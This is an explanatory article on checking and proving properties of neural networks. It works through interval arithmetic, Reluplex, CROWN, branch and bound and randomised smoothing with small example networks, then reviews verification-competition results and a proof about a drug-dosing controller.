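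Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model lined up the two numbers wrongly. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. In the second, the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying errors looked largely independent. If each column that adds up to 9 or 10 goes wrong with probability p, a sum with k such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 1 per cent, a sum with 20 of them would be right only 82 per cent of the time.

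Gemini did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made occasional errors when it didn't use the program or copied the result incorrectly.

Researchers also train small models on arithmetic alone, then test them on numbers longer than any in the training data. Length should not affect a model that has learned the algorithm. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that transformers trained only on addition with the digits reversed generally failed beyond the training length. Also training them on related tasks, such as working out only the carries, extended the range, but the amount varied with the random seed.

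Other methods do better. The first four rows below come from a survey table in *Position as Probability* (2025). The fifth is from *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), which trains a state space model, an alternative to the transformer, to use tools. The last two are from *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025).

| Model | Task | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
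|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's place | Addition | 20 digits | 97.9% correct at 100 digits |
| Transformer with index hints and FIRE position encoding | Addition | 40 digits | 99% correct at 100 digits |
| Transformer with index hints and other position encodings | Addition | 40 digits | 0% correct at 100 digits |
| Transformer with calibrated attention | Addition | 6 digits | 100% correct at 50 digits |
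| State space model with tools | Multiplication | 20 digits | Correct up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested |
| Papazov and colleagues' agent | Decimal addition | 3 digits | No errors found up to 2,450 digits |
| Papazov and colleagues' agent | Decimal multiplication | 5 digits | No errors found up to 180 digits |

Papazov and colleagues' addition result is the most striking because it needed only 225 training examples. Their model moves around a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time, as a pupil does a sum on squared paper. It learned from recordings of every move a correct program made. These recordings are far more informative than a list of sums and answers.

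Papazov and colleagues counted the model as able to add numbers of a given length only if it answered correctly on five random pairs of exactly that length, five random pairs of at most that length, and all 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit. Five correct answers on random pairs would not, on their own, rule out an error rate as high as 45 per cent. However, a 2,450-digit addition takes about 12 million moves, so each correct answer is a long test of the learned rules.

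The repeated-digit pairs matter because an earlier model, the Neural GPU, had failed on inputs like them. Some trained copies could add random binary numbers of 2,000 digits, but every copy failed on certain highly regular inputs, and a test on random pairs alone would have missed these failures.

Papazov and colleagues rely on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two such agents always behave alike. A proof for one particular agent could still be possible, and their decimal addition agent is small, with 8,900 parameters.

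*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that an idealised network can learn to add binary numbers exactly. The training examples are the local rules of binary addition, such as what to do with two ones in the same column, encoded so that the rules do not interfere. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes only 40 examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. The trained model applies the rules repeatedly and rounds its output after each step.

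Back de Luca and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure executes the addition exactly. They prove the same for multiplication and for an instruction from which any computer program can be built. The theorem applies to the average of many two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, so it does not certify any particular finite network. Preparing the 40 examples also requires writing out the algorithm for addition.

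## How is a property of a network proved?

Albarghouthi divides the methods for proving a property into two families. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the property into a system of equations and inequalities and solve it. Abstraction-based methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once but lose some precision. The strongest verifiers now combine both.

Network A, which outputs ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) with z = x1 − x2, is small enough to try the main methods by hand. The property to prove is an upper limit on its output:

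A(x1, x2) ≤ 1 for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

The property is true, because A equals |x1 − x2|. A verifier has to establish it from the weights and the input ranges alone.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, and works forward from the inputs:

- x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1].
- z = x1 − x2 lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].
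- −z lies in [−1, 1].
- ReLU(z) lies in [0, 1].
- ReLU(−z) lies in [0, 1].
- A = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) lies in [0 + 0, 1 + 1] = [0, 2].

The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would need both ReLUs to return 1 for the same input, so z would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each ReLU separately, without accounting for their dependence on the same z. In a deep network, the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer.

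### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each ReLU depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the height u. A straight line joining the two ends of the graph never passes below it, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In network A, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1:

- ReLU(z) ≤ 1 × (z + 1)/(1 + 1) = (z + 1)/2.
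- ReLU(−z) ≤ 1 × (−z + 1)/(1 + 1) = (−z + 1)/2.
- A ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The two z terms cancel, which leaves a limit of 1 for every input. This proves the property, and the limit can't be improved because A(1, 0) = 1.

### Splitting on the sign of z

Interval arithmetic also gives the right answer if it treats the two signs of z separately, as the earlier proof by hand did.

If z is at least 0:

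- z lies in [0, 1] and −z lies in [−1, 0].
- ReLU(z) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−z) = 0.
- A lies in [0, 1].

If z is negative:

- z lies in [−1, 0) and −z lies in (0, 1].
- ReLU(z) = 0 and ReLU(−z) lies in (0, 1].
- A lies in (0, 1].

The output is at most 1 in both cases, and the two cases cover every input. Because each split can double the number of cases, much research on verifiers aims to reduce the number of splits needed.

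### Searching the cases with a logic solver

An exact method searches for a counterexample, which for network A is a pair of inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 that gives an output above 1. Every constraint in this search is linear except those from the ReLUs. A ReLU with input p and output r has two linear cases: either p ≥ 0 and r = p, or p ≤ 0 and r = 0.

Programs called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle such mixtures of logical choices and arithmetic. The simplest approach is to try every combination of cases and solve each resulting linear problem with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the ACAS Xu networks, avoids solving most of these linear problems by delaying the choice between cases.

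The simplex method gives every variable a tentative value and repairs violated constraints one after another. Reluplex extends this to ReLUs, whose inputs and outputs may disagree for a while. The worked example in *Reluplex* has the same equations as network A, with z limited to the range from 0 to 1, and asks whether the output can be at least 0.5. The search begins with every variable at 0 and goes as follows:

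1. The output must be at least 0.5, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is wrong, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input is z, so z becomes 0.5.
5. The second ReLU's input is −z, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is still 0, which is correct.

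Every constraint now holds, and z = 0.5 answers the question. Reluplex never had to choose a case.

Reluplex splits on a ReLU when repeated repairs don't settle it. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs. After a split, the solver recalculates the ranges of the other variables, which often fixes more ReLUs as on or off. They found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the rest. If a case leads to a contradiction, such as a lower limit above an upper limit, the solver works out which earlier choice caused it and can undo several choices at once.

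These savings are large. Each ACAS Xu network has about 2 × 10^90 combinations, but Reluplex proved property 3 (the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching) for 42 networks in just under eight hours, using 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network. General-purpose tools did much worse. On eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each, two SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

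### The mixed-integer encoding

The choice between the two cases can also be written as a number. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and engineers have mature software for solving such problems. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. For a ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output r, the constraints are

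- r ≥ 0,
- r ≥ z,
- r ≤ u × a,
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a), and
- a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

A solver usually begins by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, because the problem is then linear and easy to solve. For the first ReLU of network A, the third and fourth constraints become r ≤ a and r ≤ z + 1 − a. Adding them gives 2r ≤ z + 1, or r ≤ (z + 1)/2, the linear bound from before. The second ReLU gives r ≤ (−z + 1)/2, so the output is at most 1 and the solver can stop. If the relaxed problem had not settled the question, the solver would have tried a = 0 and a = 1 separately for one ReLU and repeated the process.

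A ReLU needs no such variable if l is at least 0, because it is always on, or if u is at most 0, because it is always off. Tight limits l and u therefore remove much of the search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs to tighten them only for ReLUs that could still be either on or off.

They tested this on a digit classifier trained for robustness, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Verifying an image took 3.52 seconds on average, including 3.44 seconds to find the ranges, and the solver needed no search for at least half the images. When they calculated the ranges over all possible images instead of the small region around each one, the average rose to 58 seconds. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on the related task of finding the smallest change that alters a label.

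### Bound propagation in deeper networks

Network A has one layer of ReLUs, so its linear bounds took only three lines to derive. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that computes linear bounds for networks with many layers. CROWN bounds each ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below.

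CROWN starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To find an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line. A ReLU with a negative weight gets its lower line, because subtracting less can't make the sum smaller, so the limit stays valid. The result is a linear formula in the previous layer's ReLUs, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain. It then finds the formula's maximum by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if the coefficient is negative.

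The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs ranges for the earlier layers first. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the usual order. Interval arithmetic gives rough ranges and identifies the ReLUs that are always on or always off. Backward passes from the intermediate layers then tighten the ranges of the remaining ReLUs, and a final pass bounds the output. Skipping the intermediate passes saves time but gives looser bounds.

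The upper line for a ReLU is fixed, but there are many possible lower lines. Any line αz through the origin, with a slope α between 0 and 1, stays on or below the graph. The choice of slope doesn't affect the upper limit for network A because neither ReLU has a negative weight. It does in the following network, which takes the same inputs:

T(x1, x2) = ReLU(z) − 2ReLU(z − 0.5).

As z goes from −1 to 1, the output stays at 0 until z = 0, rises to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Its graph looks like a tent, and its true maximum is 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1. Using the upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second gives

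T ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)z + 0.5 + α.

| Slope α | Formula | Largest value for z in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5z + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.5z + 1.5 | 3 |

A slope of 0.25 gives the best limit available from these lines. CROWN chooses slopes by a rule of thumb. A later version, alpha-CROWN, starts from those slopes and improves them by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, while keeping the weights fixed. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping early can leave the limit loose but never makes it wrong. Each improvement step repeats the backward pass, so alpha-CROWN takes more computation than CROWN.

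Plain CROWN is fast, and Zhang and colleagues report a result for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also handles smooth nonlinear steps such as the sigmoid, for which the upper and lower lines are different.

### Branch and bound

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the tent network's output never exceeds 0.6. The property is true, but the best limit from the lines above is 0.75, so the answer is "unknown". Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of z proves the property.

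If z is negative, z − 0.5 is negative too. Both ReLUs are off and T = 0.

If z ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, so only the second ReLU needs a linear bound. This gives T ≤ z − 2α(z − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)z + α. With a slope of α = 0.5, this upper bound is 0.5.

Both limits are below 0.6, so the property holds. The second ReLU can still be on or off when z is at least 0, but the proof doesn't need to split it.

Branch and bound automates this. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the verifier keeps a list of open cases, starting with only the original problem. For each case it calculates a guaranteed margin, which for the tent network is 0.6 minus the upper limit. If the margin is positive, the case is closed. If it is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU that is not yet fixed and splits the case in two, one with that ReLU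 on and one with it off. For the tent network, the margin is −0.15 at the start, then 0.6 in the case where z is negative and 0.1 in the other.

When no cases remain on the list, the verifier has proved the property. If a case fixes every ReLU, the network is linear there, and a linear solver can determine exactly whether a counterexample exists. Branch and bound is therefore complete even though the bounds it uses are not. Verifiers can also split input ranges instead of ReLUs, as the PyRAT tool did for smaller networks in the 2026 competition.

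Splits normally improve the margin, but a split can make it worse because the search for good slopes can end up with worse ones in the smaller case. Ren and colleagues tested alpha,beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, on five image classifiers and found that between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of individual splits left the margin no worse. They used this pattern to fix several ReLUs at once and skip the cases in between, which cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

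### How alpha,beta-CROWN combines the methods

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow. Bound propagation is much faster but cannot make full use of a split. If a case assumes that z ≥ 0, CROWN can replace ReLU(z) with z, but it still includes inputs for which z is negative when it maximises the final formula.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) solves this with a second set of adjustable numbers, called β. In a case where z ≥ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 to an upper limit cannot lower it for any input in the case, so the limit stays valid there. The added term can cancel part of the formula that would otherwise be large outside the case. In the tent network with z ≥ 0 and a poor slope of 1, the formula is 1 − z, which reaches 2 at z = −1, outside the case. With β = 1, the formula becomes 1 − z + z = 1, the true maximum of 1 − z over the inputs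 in the case.

Alpha,beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes and the β values together using gradient methods. These calculations are multiplications and additions of large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly and for many cases in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that the method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

Ladner and colleagues list further parts of the version that won the 2026 competition. It adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that tighten the limits by ruling out impossible combinations of values. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using the tight ranges from alpha-CROWN for l and u. It also extends the splitting to nonlinear steps other than ReLU.

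### Randomised smoothing

All the methods above examine the network's weights and become harder to apply as the network grows. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network many times, but it certifies a different classifier, built from the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) takes any classifier f and defines a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

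Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely label under this noise, and pB the probability of the next most likely one. Then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A bound on this distance limits the total change to the image, whereas the robustness properties described earlier limit the change to each pixel.

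The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, then among all classifiers with a given pA, the one whose probability of giving the original label falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That classifier still gives the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula for R when pB = 1 − pA. Since f could be that worst classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

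Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. A small first batch of noisy copies suggests the most likely label, and a much larger second batch measures how often f gives it. For example, take σ = 0.5 and suppose f answers "cat" for 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The observed share is 0.99, but chance could have made it slightly too high. A standard statistical formula gives 0.989 as a lower limit on pA with 99.9 per cent confidence, and pB is then at most 0.011. The certified radius is

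R = 0.25 × (2.29 + 2.29) ≈ 1.145.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, this distance is enough to turn one value from black to white. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, each value can change by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, so the procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. An engineer who certifies 1,000 images should therefore allow for about one false certificate, with no way to tell which. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

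The guarantee applies to g and not to f, which may still have an adversarial example right next to x. Engineers who want the guarantee have to deploy the noisy vote g in place of f. They can only estimate the vote, and the prediction procedure abstains when the result is too close. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies and abstained on 12 per cent of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker could cause more abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

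Noise also makes images harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images. In the same experiments, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 67 to 44 per cent as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. Researchers have since used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also mentions a line of negative results about the method.

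### What an answer is worth

| Method | What a positive answer certifies | Main cost | What "unknown" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | The property, for every input in the set | About the same as running the network a few times | The ranges were too loose, or the property is false |
| CROWN and alpha-CROWN | The same | Backward passes through the network, repeated many times in alpha-CROWN | The lines were too loose, or the property is false |
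| Reluplex and mixed-integer programs | The same | A search that can double with each undecided ReLU | Time ran out |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | The same | Bound propagation for every case | Time ran out |
| Randomised smoothing | That the smoothed classifier's label is constant within a radius, with a stated confidence | Around 100,000 runs of the network per image | The vote was too close for the number of samples |

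A result of "unknown" is not evidence for or against a property. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 on network A's output, so it returns "unknown" both for "the output is at most 1", which is true, and for "the output is at most 0.9", which is false. Running it for longer does not change these results. An exact method can also return "unknown" if it has a time limit, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that more time lets it prove or disprove more properties.

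Because bounds alone cannot produce a counterexample, many tools search for one separately. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, first searches with gradient descent, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if these fail. Such a search cannot replace the bounds, though. Another entry, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and may report that a property holds when it finds no violation. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's warning that these results are unsound, since the search may have missed an input that violates the property.

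## What has been proved, and for networks of what size?

The broadest evidence comes from the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, whose 2026 results Ladner and colleagues report. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

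The competition's main track, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Alpha,beta-CROWN won, settling 3,164 instances (94 per cent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Place | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
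|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. A simple search is often enough to show that a network fails, but most of the proofs needed branch and bound, a more elaborate method.

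The winner's 94 per cent is its success rate on the competition's instances, not on neural networks in general. Almost a third of these instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The people who propose benchmarks also select the instances, often choosing ones that are useful for comparing tools. Some proposers remove images that plain CROWN can already verify, which makes the benchmark harder, and some remove images for which a quick attack finds a counterexample.

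### A verifier written mostly by an AI

Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, came second. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. They say they "vibe-coded" it, meaning that they directed an AI system that wrote the code. They used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, over two months. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes like those in alpha-CROWN, and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

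The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool from the same university. It came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half as many benchmarks as Vibecheck.

Vibecheck did little to extend what verifiers can prove. It settled more instances than the winner on only one regular benchmark, by 178 to 177. It does show that two people and an AI system can now build a strong verifier in two months when most of the methods are already published.

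### Networks from 275 to 138 million parameters

The following table gives alpha,beta-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks. "False" means it found a counterexample, and "open" means it gave no answer in time.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Input region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | A Lyapunov function falls at the next step | Ring-shaped sets of states | 68 proved, 12 false |
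| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | The class stays the same | A box in 30 dimensions around variants of one sentence | 418 proved, 662 false |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on the advisory | Ranges of up to five flight measurements | 139 proved, 47 false |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same | Changes of up to 1/255 in each of 3,072 values | 123 proved, 77 open |
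| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same | Changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps per value | 0 proved, 36 false, 9 open |
| Indoor robot vision (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same | Camera shifts of 0.01 mm or turns of 0.00025 degrees | 93 proved, 6 false, 1 open |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | The label stays the same | Small changes to 9,408 values | 139 proved, 38 false, 23 open |
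| Lattice networks (TLLVerifyBench) | 17,000 to 67 million | The output is above or below a given number | Two inputs, each from −2 to 2 | 20 proved, 12 false |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same | From one pixel to the whole image | 18 proved |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu problems. In 2017, checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and alpha,beta-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but better methods clearly matter too, since general-purpose solvers failed in 2017 even on most of the simple problems.

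VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow a single pixel to change and others the whole image. The benchmark's description does not state how much each pixel may change, and a proof for changes of one brightness step guarantees much less than a proof for changes of 20. The proofs also cover only 18 regions, which exclude nearly all of the network's possible inputs.

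The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet alpha,beta-CROWN failed to settle 77 of their 200 instances, more than a third of all the instances it left unsettled in the regular track. These networks have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. On a ten-category task, they classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each value in the image to change by only one brightness step.

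Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. That result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably also have received a full score, and ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

A proof covers a network on a particular region of inputs, and the size of that region can matter more than the size of the network. For Network A, which returns |x1 − x2|, interval arithmetic over the whole domain gave an upper limit of 2 on the output, twice the true maximum. If x1 is instead limited to between 0.69 and 0.71 and x2 to between 0.19 and 0.21, the difference z lies between 0.48 and 0.52, so the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off. The network is therefore linear in this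 region, and interval arithmetic gives its exact output range, from 0.48 to 0.52.

In large networks also, if the region is small enough, most ReLUs stay either on or off throughout it, so the verifier has few cases to examine however many weights there are. This is why a proof about VGG-16 when only one input pixel varies can be easier than a proof about a much smaller network with a wide input range.

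How hard a network is to verify also depends on how many of its inputs can vary. Some of the lattice networks have 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces and check each one separately. This is impractical for an image with thousands of values. For the vision transformers' images, halving each value's range just once would produce 2^3,072 pieces.

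Some properties cannot be proved, even with a better verifier, because they are false. The traffic-sign networks have about a hundredth of VGG-16's parameters, and the better two recognise over 95 per cent of German signs correctly. But alpha,beta-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties and showed that 36 were false.

Training also affects how often the verifier runs out of time. Kaulen ran alpha,beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of several networks trained to make robustness easier to prove, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 6.6 per cent of the images for a network trained for changes of 2/255, but on only 1.3 per cent for a network of the same type trained for changes of 8/255, although the region to be checked was four times as wide in every direction. The 8/255 network was much less accurate on ordinary images, at 57 per cent against 84 per cent.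 Making the networks wider more than doubled the time-outs at 2/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can be either on or off in the region of interest, without changing any output. The competition included 120 instances made from both the original and rewritten networks. Alpha,beta-CROWN settled all of them, while PyRAT settled 94.

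### From one decision to a whole system

Most of these proofs concern a single output. An engineer using a network as a controller wants to know what happens after thousands of outputs, each of which changes the next input. One way to prove a result about the whole sequence is to find a property of a single step that implies the result for every later step.

The drone benchmark uses a controller trained together with a Lyapunov function V, which should fall until the drone reaches its target. In each instance, the verifier must try to prove the required condition for all states where V lies between two randomly chosen values, which form a ring around the target. Alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 instances and found counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any, although the network has just 275 parameters. Proving stability for a whole region would require rings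 that cover it without gaps, which the benchmark's random rings may not do. The proofs also apply only to the benchmark's approximate model of the drone's motion.

The cersyve benchmark concerns safety certificates, which are functions that define a set of safe states. The verifier must prove that no state in the set violates the safety rule and that the system cannot leave the set in one step. If both hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the verifier has to cover every state within stated limits, not just small regions around examples. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and include the equations of motion, so each proof is again about those equations.

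### Following the system through time

Another approach, reachability analysis, calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one time step, then uses that set to calculate the next one. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition between four such tools on 12 benchmarks.

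In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration. The car follows another at a speed of about 30, and the car ahead suddenly brakes. The distance between them must stay at or above a safe distance for the next five seconds:

safe distance = 10 + 1.4 × speed.

At a speed of 30, the safe distance is 52, and the cars start between 79 and 100 apart. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a proof about the first five seconds must cover 50 consecutive decisions from every permitted starting state. It would not cover anything after that, a slippery road or a car that cuts in.

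Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, tests whether the aircraft come too close, which the ten ACAS Xu properties do not cover. It uses nine networks from a related collision-avoidance system, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Every second, the network for the previous advisory chooses a new one, such as "do not climb". A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The model assumes that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed, that the intruder flies level, and that the pilot chooses accelerations from a specified set, so a proof would not cover a pilot who ignored the advice.

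Three of the four tools can model a network that makes a decision at fixed intervals and holds it until the next one. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous control, so its developers analysed a modified version of each benchmark in which the network responds at every instant.

Reachability analysis becomes less precise over long periods because each calculated set is slightly larger than the true one, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. The ARCH benchmarks described by Sasaki and colleagues cover periods such as 5, 10 or 20 seconds. A hospital would want a much longer guarantee for a system that gives drugs to a patient.

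### Vancomycert

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) study a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the network gives. The network has five inputs, which are that concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Its two hidden layers have 128 and 64 ReLUs, and it has about 9,000 parameters in all.

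The proof uses a standard model that treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D × ka / (V × (ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke × t) − e^(−ka × t)),

where ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, ke is the rate at which it removes it, and V is the volume of the container. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so it can be written as p × D, where p is a constant that depends on ka, ke and V.

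The network therefore has to satisfy only one condition at each decision. For every concentration c between 0 and the safe limit,

c + p × dose ≤ safe limit.

Suppose the safe limit is 20 and each milligram raises the peak by 0.01. If the concentration is already 12, the network may give at most 800 milligrams.

The argument for all later times is a proof by induction:

1. Before a new dose, the concentration is c, which is within the safe limit.
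2. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so every earlier dose has passed its peak and its contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most p × dose.
4. The total therefore stays at or below c + p × dose, which is within the limit, until the next dose. The argument then repeats.

Sirman and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, a proof-checking program like Agda. Marabou, a neural network verifier, checked the condition on the network for patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts in a stated range. The Vehicle language connected the two parts, much as it did for the car in the crosswind. This division is useful because Marabou can check the network without handling exponentials or time, while Rocq can check the rest of the argument without handling the network's weights.

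The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The patient's body follows the one-container model, and the values of ka, ke and V supplied for the patient are correct.
- The controller knows the exact concentration at each decision.
- Marabou's answer is correct. Rocq accepts it as an axiom and does not check it.

The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. Doctors treat serious vancomycin-sensitive infections through a drip, because the gut absorbs very little of the drug, so the theorem does not describe the usual treatment. Sirman and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model and present the work as a demonstration of the method.

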